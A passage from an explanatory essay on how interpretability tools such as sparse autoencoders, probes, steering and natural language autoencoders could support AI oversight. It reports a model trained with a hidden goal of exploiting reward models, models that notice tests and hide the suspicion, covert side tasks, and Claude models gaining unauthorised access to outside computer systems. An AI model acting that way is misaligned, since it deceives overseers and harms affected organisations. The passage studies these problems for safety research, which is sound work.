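The reconstruction was still rough. With all the pieces switched on, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the pieces marked as needed switched on, it predicted text only as well as the original had after 12%. A determined search could also find combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal ruined the output.

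As a test of control, Bushnaq and colleagues edited a single piece so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", to make a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect and disturbed the model's other behaviour less. They acknowledge that they chose this task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons.

### Better tools or no right answer

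These results could mean that the tools are immature. Larger dictionaries capture features that smaller ones miss, and ROLE found a structure that every hand-made scheme had missed. Feature splitting also looks like a defect of particular tools, since a different method mostly eliminated it.

Disagreement between runs has been harder to remove. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with a different random seed, the directions the pieces wrote to had an average similarity of only 0.48 to their closest counterparts, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders with the standard training scored 0.61 and 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is necessarily one correct decomposition. Networks learn well partly because many different settings of the weights do the same job, and many decompositions may likewise be faithful to one network. Leask and colleagues are also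 unsure whether a unique set of basic units exists.

Having several correct descriptions isn't necessarily a problem, as long as they all lead to the same predictions about how the network would behave after an edit. But current tools are much better at suggesting what to test than at ruling anything out. If a dictionary contains an entry that seems to represent a hidden goal, people can edit it and see whether the behaviour changes, however the entry was found. Not finding such an entry is only weak evidence that the network has no hidden goal, because another run on the same data might have found one, or the goal might be in the part that the dictionary didn't reconstruct.

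*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only learns to reconstruct activations, however good, can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In ARC's example of the guarded diamond, "the diamond is there" and "the footage shows the diamond" could be two such features. To separate them, someone has to guess what the network might be representing and use that guess to find inputs on which the features differ.

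## What follows when the structure is only approximate

Even after researchers have found a variable in a network and shown that the network uses it, an overseer still has to decide whether to treat it as exact. When McCoy and colleagues edited the symbolic structure they had found in GPT-OSS, the output changed as predicted 90.3% of the time, which is high for an experiment. Whether that is high enough for an oversight plan depends on which inputs the edits fail on and how many consecutive steps the plan involves.

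### Interference between overlapping roles

Unbinding a tensor product is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, even if they overlap. Take the roles (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose inner product is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The vector (1, −4/3) reads the first role without picking up the second, because its inner product is 1 with the first and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 with the second. But this vector has length 5/3 instead of 1, so it magnifies unrelated noise in the activations by up to that factor.

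If there are more roles than dimensions, such vectors can't exist for every role. Thirteen dimensions can hold 26 role vectors of length 1, with every pair having an inner product of 0.2 or −0.2. Suppose each role has a random value of +1 or −1, and the network stores the sum of the role vectors, each multiplied by its value. The inner product of this sum with one role vector gives that role's value plus interference from the other 25, each contributing 0.2 or −0.2. The interference has variance 25 × 0.04 = 1, so its standard deviation is also 1, as large as the signal. The reading has the wrong sign about 16% of the time, counting half of the ties as errors. The linear readout with the smallest squared error makes the same sign errors, because the vectors cover the 13 dimensions evenly and that readout is therefore half of this one.

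Interference is weaker when most roles are empty. If only five of the 26 roles hold a value, the interference on a filled role is at most 0.8, so its reading always has the correct sign. But an empty role gives a reading of +1 or −1 one time in sixteen, when all five contributions have the same sign. An overseer checking whether a network has a certain kind of goal could therefore mistake an empty role for one that holds such a goal.

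The network might not make the same mistake as a linear probe, because it doesn't have to read its own activations linearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two features that share a single dimension, where one could use the positive numbers and the other the negative numbers. As both features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative results to zero recovers them almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. So a noisy reading from a linear probe may be caused by the probe itself.

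### Ten steps in a row

If an overseer makes ten edits or takes ten readings, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.903, all ten succeed with probability 0.903¹⁰, or about 0.36. For all ten to succeed with probability 0.99, each would have to succeed with probability of about 0.999.

The average also combines kinds of edit that differ in reliability. Moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time, and ten edits that reliable would all succeed 82% of the time. Moving a prepositional phrase worked 89.2% of the time, which would lower the chance of ten successes to 32%.

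These figures assume that the steps fail independently, which may not be true. The chance that all ten succeed could be as high as 90.3% if the same difficult inputs cause every failure, or as low as 3% if the failures fall on different inputs, because ten failure rates of 9.7% add up to 97%. Each edit can also push the activations a little further from anything the network produces by itself, so the tenth may be less reliable than the first, though later layers may correct small errors before they do any harm.

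How errors interact can matter more than their size. *ReSAE* (2026) compares two kinds of sparse autoencoder on Pythia-1.4B, a small language model. One kind reconstructed each layer's activations less closely, but the model predicted text better when that kind's reconstructions replaced several layers' activations at once. Fit to each layer was therefore a poor guide to which kind would work better across several layers.

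### Average failures and rare ones

A good average is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose an overseer wants to show that an edit fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs. At that rate, a system that handles a million requests a day would still fail about 100 times a day. The overseer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence, because if the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. If one test fails, the overseer needs about 47,000. McCoy and colleagues made 100 attempts at each kind of edit, and even 100 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%.

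The calculation works only if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive. For example, thirty thousand tests on short lists wouldn't have revealed that the positional variable Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied is unreliable in the middle of long lists.

### Readings that are cleaner than the network

A tool that looks for symbols may report a cleaner structure than the network has. Suppose a network represents the goal "finish the task" as (1, 0) and the goal "please the user" as (0, 1), and its activation is (0.6, 0.4). A tool that picks the nearest symbol will display "finish the task" without showing that it rounded the activation to (1, 0). If later layers use the mixture, the network may sometimes act to please the user instead.

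Testing only idealised activations can hide the problem. The overseer might put (1, 0) into the network and find that it behaves well, although it normally runs on (0.6, 0.4). When McCoy and colleagues reconstructed sentences from full stops in GPT-OSS, for example, someone who tested only idealised activations would have expected 4 errors in 100 sentences instead of the actual 29. It is safer to run both versions and study the inputs for which their outputs differ.

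It also matters whether the deviations from the symbols are noise or help the model perform its tasks. If they are noise, developers could in principle run the model on activations with the deviations removed, which would make the symbolic description exact with little loss of performance. GPT-OSS did almost as well on such activations in six tasks, so the deviations contributed little there. But McCoy and colleagues chose those tasks because they have symbolic solutions, and they suspect that deviations contribute more in ordinary language, where much of the structure may not be discrete.

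Some apparent deviations from symbolic structure may be structure too. McCoy and colleagues point out that tensor products can also represent a role filled by a weighted blend of fillers. The activation (0.6, 0.4) could then accurately represent a compromise between two goals, and rounding it would discard what the overseer most needs to know. Similarly, Shi and colleagues note that the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct can contain predictable structure as well as noise.

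### Defining the size of an error

Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often a network and a simpler description of it disagree after corresponding changes to both, but not how large the disagreements are. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) measures their size by translating the detailed system's result into the description's terms and using a distance function to compare it with the result the description predicts. The description has an error of at most α if this distance never exceeds α for any input and change.

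They also define versions that account for how likely each input is. One uses the average distance over inputs, and another uses the probability that the distance reaches some serious level β. Average and worst-case errors can differ greatly. If a description is right on 9,999 of 10,000 equally likely inputs and off by 1 on the last, its worst-case error is 1 but its average error is 0.0001. The distance function can also be chosen, so an overseer could count a mistake about whether an action is authorised much more heavily than one about its wording.

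Scientists often have good reason to leave out rare cases. As Beckers and colleagues observe, when we set a room to 70°F, we don't consider heating one corner to an extreme and freezing the rest to reach that average. We can ignore that case because we know roughly how a heater with a fan spreads warmth. Nobody knows as well which states a language model's activations will reach on strange inputs, so an overseer has less justification for leaving those states out.

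A small error can also grow when researchers describe a copy of the network rather than the network itself, as they do with replacement models built from transcoders. Beckers and colleagues prove that if the copy is within α of the original and the description fits the copy exactly, then the description is within kα of the original, where k is the largest factor by which the mapping can magnify a difference. This factor can be large. For example, if an activation is −0.01 in the original and 0.01 in the copy, and the mapping turns negative numbers into 0 ("false") and positive numbers into 1 ("true"), then a difference of 0.02 becomes a difference of 1, which is fifty times larger.

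### Finding the inputs on which a description holds

A middling score could mean that a description is slightly wrong everywhere or completely wrong on some inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by sorting the inputs. They swap the proposed variable between two inputs, in both directions, and link the pair if the network gives the predicted answer both times. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

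In one experiment, GPT-2 Small was trained to compute "(a and b) or c", with each of a, b and c true half the time. One location in the network seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 78%. Swapping that location's contents between inputs worked well when "a and b" was false for both inputs. The answer is then simply c, which suggests that the location held only c. If a, b and c are independent, such a location would score 81% on this test. The 78% score therefore came from a description that named the wrong variable, not from one that was nearly right.

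The method also recovered Gur-Arieh and colleagues' result about position. In lists of ten clauses, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's position variable worked for the first three clauses and the last, but not for the six in between. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features could pick out new inputs on which 98% of swaps worked. An overseer could use a classifier like this to decide when to trust a reading and when to ask for another check.

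But a high score within a group isn't always informative. Li and colleagues tested a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that was meant to hold the language spoken in a city. It passed only 14.3% of the swaps overall, but about 98% of those among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything, so an edit with no effect would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large groups of cities and doesn't represent language in general.

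They tested the classifiers on new inputs of the same kind, so it is unclear whether a classifier would detect that an unfamiliar input falls outside the reliable group. Most of their descriptions had a single variable. They warn that when several variables interact, accumulated errors may make large reliable groups hard to find.

### Putting bounds on a score

Any score from a limited number of tests has a margin of error. The usual margins are wrong if researchers keep checking the results and stop when they like them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces them with bounds that hold at every stage of testing at once, so an evaluator can stop at any time and still claim 95% confidence. The evaluator can also test suspected weak spots more often. If one kind of swap is tested twice as often as the declared test conditions specify, each result of that kind counts half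 as much, so the extra tests don't skew the estimate.

Asiaee tried this on simplified versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The best version kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some of these units' activations between two images, in both the original and the simplified network, and compared the outputs. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. At 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%, and no simplified network came close to certification.

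The same simplified network can pass or fail depending on how severe the swaps are, so a certificate means little unless it states their severity. Asiaee also stresses that the method certifies only the chosen score under the chosen conditions. It can't show that the score measures the right thing, so a contrived mapping that scores well could also be certified.

### Checking the error measures

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the usual scores measure the right thing. It uses ten systems with known explanations, including a simulated gas, an early microprocessor, and a transformer compiled from a known program. The researchers constructed wrong explanations of each system and checked which of more than thirty measures could distinguish them from the right ones. Measures based on causal interventions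 did best overall. But interchange intervention accuracy, which most of the studies of variables in language models rely on, detected only two of six subtle mistakes when each was tested separately.

Their own measure, the *causal abstraction error*, detected all six mistakes. It can compare intermediate variables as well as final outputs, and it sometimes puts random values in the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. This should make no difference if those parts are irrelevant. Versions of the measure without this step missed two of the six.

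That step would be hard to apply to a claim about one variable in a language model. The output depends heavily on the rest of the network, so randomising the rest would wreck the output even if the claim were true. The measure is better suited to explanations that cover everything a system does on a narrow task. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't rule out contrived mappings.

Their results on rare mistakes are partly encouraging. They tested a wrong explanation of transformers that rank the numbers in a list. The explanation fails only when the first number is the smallest, which happens less often in longer lists, and the number of interventions needed to expose the mistake rose in proportion to the list's length. In general, exposing an explanation that is wrong on a fraction p of inputs takes on the order of 1/p interventions, regardless of the network's size. But a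 mistake that affects one input in a million would take millions of interventions to find, unless the overseer had some idea where to look.

### What different plans can tolerate

Developers who extract a whole program but keep running the network will have trouble proving things about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 tiny transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They understood the mechanism well. A single attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models. A proof that used part of the explanation needed about four million times less computation but guaranteed only 95% accuracy. Another that needed even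 less computation guaranteed about 70%, and some cruder proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

The models were just as accurate whichever proof Gross and colleagues used. The guarantees were weaker because a proof has to allow for all the unexplained parts combining in the most harmful way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. Larger networks have far more parts in which such errors can build up. Running the extracted program instead of the network avoids this problem, but the program is somewhat less capable.

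A plan that rewrites a single goal needs fewer steps, but its errors can spread to other variables. In the example with 26 roles, changing one role's value from +1 to −1 shifts the reading of each of the other 25 by 0.4. So an edit that gives the network the intended goal could also change what it appears to believe or plan, and a test of the goal alone would miss this. Plans that only read a variable don't have this problem, and an overseer can discard a reading if something indicates that it is doubtful.

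Warning signals don't need an exact variable, but strong interference can make them unreliable too. Suppose one of the 26 roles records whether an output is harmful (+1) or harmless (−1). To catch 99% of harmful outputs, the overseer would have to set the alarm threshold so low that about two-thirds of harmless outputs also triggered it. Averaging nine readings with independent interference would cut the noise to a third, and the sign would then be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But readings from neighbouring words may share most of their interference, so averaging them might help much less. Selecting or training a model against a readout can also make the readout less reliable, so error rates measured beforehand may no longer apply.

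## What oversight work has achieved with internal evidence

Developers already look inside their models when judging whether they are safe to release. In most published cases, a clue or a rough signal helped, and nobody had to find an exact variable.

### An objective that researchers planted

Measuring how well people can find hidden goals in ordinary models is hard, because nobody knows which goals those models have. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the separate networks that score a chatbot's answers during training, even when users would be worse off. One such flaw is giving higher scores to answers that have some irrelevant feature.

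Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them worked out the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, adversarial behavioural tests, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

The successful teams had the training data as well, so the result doesn't isolate the value of examining the model's internals. It also doesn't show that the model stored its objective in a discrete variable. A dictionary entry that seems to concern reward models is useful if it helps an investigator choose which documents to search for, and those documents can then confirm the suspicion.

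A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises naturally. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the model readily disclosed its objective until researchers used further intensive training to stop it from doing so. Anthropic takes some comfort from how much work this required, because it suggests that small mistakes in normal training are unlikely to produce a coherent hidden goal.

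### Descriptions in whole sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to the same planted model with a new tool. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it rewrites activations as English text instead of a list of dictionary entries. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

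1. The first copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the first copy when the reproduction is close, and makes the second copy better at reproducing.

Both copies first learn from ordinary summaries of text, because without this preparation the first copy writes nonsense. At that stage, the reproductions account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations. By the end of training they account for 60–80%, leaving 20–40% unexplained.

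Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the descriptions to AI agents and had them audit the planted model. These agents found the root cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools did, and they could succeed without the training data. Working without the data matters in real audits because a goal that emerged by accident might not appear in any particular document.

Because sentences can express who deceived whom, these descriptions come closer to Chalmers's thought logging than a list of active features does. But the training rewards accurate reproduction, not truth, and the descriptions often contain invented details. For example, if a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several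 neighbouring tokens. They established this by comparing claims about the text with the text itself, but nobody can use that method to check claims about what the model secretly believes.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, objects that people can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the tool may invent the thoughts an overseer is watching for. This objection has force if the overseer treats the descriptions as a log, but much less if they are treated as leads, as Anthropic did when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. One such message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers followed the lead to a batch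 of faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses were still in the original language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to change the model's behavior by editing the descriptions. They repeated the carrot and rabbit experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, and the description at the line break again mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference between the two. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions therefore have some causal connection to the model's plan, but they are far too imprecise to use for rewriting a goal.

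### Probes against dictionaries

Researchers have also compared sparse autoencoders with much simpler tools. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders would help detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those in the training data. There was good reason to expect they would, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful dictionary entries should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples.

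The sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes. The probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar messages. Classifiers restricted to a few of the autoencoder's entries handled familiar messages adequately but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Probes given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than probes given the activations themselves, so the reconstruction had lost some useful information.

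Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a broader comparison on more than a hundred classification tasks. They focused on difficult conditions where a more meaningful description of the activations ought to help most: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. In each condition, the dictionary-based probes did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard method that takes a weighted sum of the activations. The probes won on some individual tasks, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. The dictionaries had also looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor data, but simple methods did about as well.

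*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls these results "substantially more negative" than those its two lead researchers had posted a few months earlier. It also suggests that how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations may be a poor guide to how useful it is.

These comparisons favour the simpler tool, the probe, partly because each task comes with labelled examples, which are all a probe needs. Someone who suspects a model of having an unknown goal has no examples to label, so a dictionary might still help there. For known dangers, the comparisons are encouraging even if networks don't contain tidy symbols, because a probe doesn't need them.

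### DeepMind's turn to simpler methods

Neel Nanda, who led the study of addition on a clock, now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team. During 2025, the team gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks and turned to problems on which it can measure progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the new approach. Researchers choose a *proxy task*, a measurable stand-in for a safety goal, and start with the simplest methods available, such as questioning the model, reading its written reasoning, training a probe, or *steering* (adding a chosen direction to the activations as the model runs). They design more complicated methods only if these fail. Curiosity-driven research is still welcome, but it should have a time limit and end with a test on a proxy task.

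*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's attempts to stop a Claude Sonnet model from noticing that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, which he described as boring but effective. The interviewer, Wiblin, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of interpretability probably dead because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

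Some researchers think this gives up too much. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that it is nearly impossible to predict the uses of the most important breakthroughs, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of theirs. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge every method against simple baselines, they will keep the methods that beat the baselines, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model.

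Which side is right depends on the oversight plan. If the plan only needs an alarm, the right test is a comparison with the best simple alarm. Retargeting needs a different test because a probe may predict a goal well without giving people anything to rewrite, as with the small Craftax agent. A proxy task based on rewriting the goal, rather than predicting it, would have revealed this problem.

### Models that notice they are being tested

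Steering is now used regularly in safety testing. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and may not mention its suspicion in its written reasoning. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used steering to suppress activations that could lead the model to believe it was being tested. It ran most of the tests behind its conclusions both with and without steering. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes a similar procedure for a later model, in which Anthropic looked for unspoken suspicion in the activations and then checked whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour.

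Researchers can't look up whether a model really suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their descriptions indirectly. The descriptions mentioned tests more often when the model was reading test conversations than when it was reading real ones, and less often after researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. We would expect both results if the descriptions track the model's suspicion on average. The results give much less assurance that the model suspects nothing in any single conversation where the descriptions don't mention a test.

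Steering a model along a direction that lowers its suspicion in most cases is useful even without a discrete variable for "this is a test", because any change in behaviour shows that the original test was misleading. If the behaviour stays the same, either the suspicion made no difference or the steering failed to remove it. An overseer could tell which if they knew exactly where the network stored the belief.

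### The weight that risk reports put on internals

Anthropic publishes risk reports assessing how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm. In February 2026, it wrote that it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in Claude Opus 4.6, based on simulated scenarios, outside testing, monitoring of early use, and interpretability. But it acknowledged that it didn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict by studying a model in isolation. It compared this limit to that of neuroscience, which can't yet be used to rule out that a person is lying.

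Much of the argument therefore rests on the model's limitations. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong, overlooked tools it had been given and deleted files by accident, even in kinds of work emphasised in its training. Anthropic considered it implausible that such a model could hide a goal through a large number of tests without slipping up. When testers asked the model to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, it succeeded 18% of the time. In three major exercises with deliberately misaligned models, Anthropic's auditing methods caught at least the large majority of the concerning behaviours. However, Anthropic knew of no way to rule out misbehaviour in situations it hadn't tested, and it expected narrow behaviours planted through poisoned data to be especially hard to catch.

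METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. METR disagreed with the report mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that the model may have recognised the tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers more capable models, including one that only Anthropic's staff use. Its definition of misalignment, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), is unusual because it concerns computations rather than behaviour. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. Anthropic adds that understanding a computation this well might require interpretability tools that don't exist yet, and that the misalignment might never be visible from outside the model.

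Direct evidence about misalignment in this sense would have to come from inside the model. Yet the first of Anthropic's main claims, that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, rests largely on tests of behaviour. In these tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise such tests and hold back, although he finds some reassurance in the evidence from natural language autoencoders. He also notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the first claim were false. Together, the claims imply that the risk is very low, but Anthropic rated it as low rather than very low to allow for its uncertainty.

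METR examined this part of the August report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

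The argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model. If METR is right that this is why the risk is low, better safeguards or better evidence about models' goals will have to replace that argument. Today's internal evidence isn't strong enough to do so.

Behavioural evidence has large gaps too. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The company identified three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. That scan missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic did not discover the fourth incident until August. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the February report on that model came out before Anthropic knew about it. Anthropic found these incidents by searching written records and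 did not need to understand the models' activations.

Written records are also important to evaluators who compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for which METR had access to models' unedited written reasoning, among other things. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that nobody yet has a settled method for this kind of judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Internal evidence could in principle help to distinguish a model with good aims from one that has learned the tests, as long as developers don't also train the model on the internal readings.

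### Amodei's hope and Nanda's doubts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for relying on internal evidence in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes developers will eventually be able to scan a model, as a doctor scans a brain, for problems such as a tendency to deceive. He points out that people can currently discover a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, only by trying it. Seeing inside the model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. He adds that banks and operators of safety-critical systems avoid AI partly because nobody can set firm limits on what it will do.

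Internal evidence is especially attractive for detecting deception. A sufficiently capable model could tell its overseers whatever they wanted to hear, but faking its internal processing would probably be much harder. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) writes that he no longer accepts this argument. He thinks its supporters rightly distrust behavioural tests but don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools make errors, networks store overlapping concepts, and it is very hard to prove that something is absent. An overseer who has found no mechanism for deception can't easily tell whether she would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to trust that result.

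Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several, because it can catch problems that other methods miss. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an internal check misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 3% get past both. If the internal check misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, 10% still get through. A mediocre internal check is therefore useful to the extent that it catches models the behavioural tests miss.

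The two positions are closer than they first appear. Nanda edited his post after noticing that Amodei hadn't called interpretability the *only* reliable way to detect deception. He is pessimistic mainly about superintelligent systems. He doubts any current method will be reliable enough for them, but allows that large numbers of AI researchers might find something better. Amodei was describing tools he hoped people would build. In 2026 his company used internal evidence much as Nanda recommends, as one source among several.

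Readers of Nanda's post gave a reason to examine model internals. Simple methods, such as asking a model about its goals, have worked well on models that researchers deliberately misaligned. But companies put far more effort into making a commercial chatbot sound friendly than researchers put into those models. A commercial model's answers about itself may therefore be less reliable than these experiments suggest, and its activations may be better evidence.

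Another reader suggested that people who understood 99.9% of a model could get around the problem of proving absence by running only that part, leaving out anything hidden in the rest. This is a version of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace the network with an extracted program. One participant answered that, as far as he knew, no existing explanation accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. Another reply warned that even the supposedly understood part might not be safe, because each dictionary entry has an exact numerical strength as well as a label, and those numbers could carry information that the label doesn't describe.

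## Models built to be readable and outputs that can be checked

Developers could train a network so that its parts are readable from the start, or have any network write its output in a formal language that a small trusted program checks. Either approach provides symbolic structure without recovering it from an ordinary trained network. The main worry about a readable network is that information may bypass the readable parts.

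### Transformers with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so a concept can spread over many units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code with nearly all weights equal to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number they kept until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

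They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units and connections that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. In an early layer, one unit responds to any quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

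Another circuit seems to solve a small binding problem. When the code creates a set named "current", one attention head copies the name to the position of the set. When "current" appears again, a second head finds the matching name and retrieves its type.

A third circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens. If a nested list has 2 open brackets among 40 tokens and a flat list has 1 among 10, the averages are 0.05 and 0.1, so the nested list gives a weaker signal when it should give a stronger one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Such predictions are useful to overseers because they identify a failure before anyone has seen it.

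On the tested tasks, little information seems to bypass the circuits. They work with every other unit frozen at its average, and deleting them badly damages performance. But freezing units this way is an imperfect test, and it covers only the task being tested. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit, for example, have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and closing strings uses only nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. Gao and colleagues also hand-picked the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity, and in harder tasks concepts were still spread over several units. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

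Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. For comparison, the Llama model in which Yang and colleagues found variables has 70 billion weights. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train the most capable models this way, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

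They also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, using small translators called *bridges* between their activations. They changed the sparse model's quotation-mark variable from double to single and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. An edit for another task had a weaker effect. Bridges make sparse models more useful, but they bring back the original difficulty because the ordinary model may contain things that the bridges don't translate.

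An earlier approach avoids bypasses more completely. In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained transformers that people could convert into programs. If the conversion is exact, the program is the whole network, so nothing can bypass it.

### Naming the concepts in advance

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, makes only one part of its language model readable. The 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, extends an older design called the *concept bottleneck model*, which must predict named concepts and then compute its answer from them. A bird classifier of this kind might have to identify wing colour and beak shape, then use them to name the species.

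A language model needs many more concepts. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and used these to label over a trillion tokens of text. Since no list covers everything, the model's output layer adds up contributions from the named concepts, further concepts the model discovers during training, and a residual for whatever is left.

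For example, suppose the score for "cannot" as the next word is 3.0. The named concept *refusal* contributes 2.0, other named concepts 0.5, discovered concepts 0.3, and the residual 0.2. Because the contributions add up, removing *refusal* lowers the score to exactly 1.0.

Information can bypass the named concepts through the discovered concepts and the residual. Guide Labs reports that larger models rely more on concepts and less on the residual. But even a small contribution from the residual can change which word scores highest. If two words are otherwise 0.1 apart, adding 0.2 to the lower score puts that word ahead.

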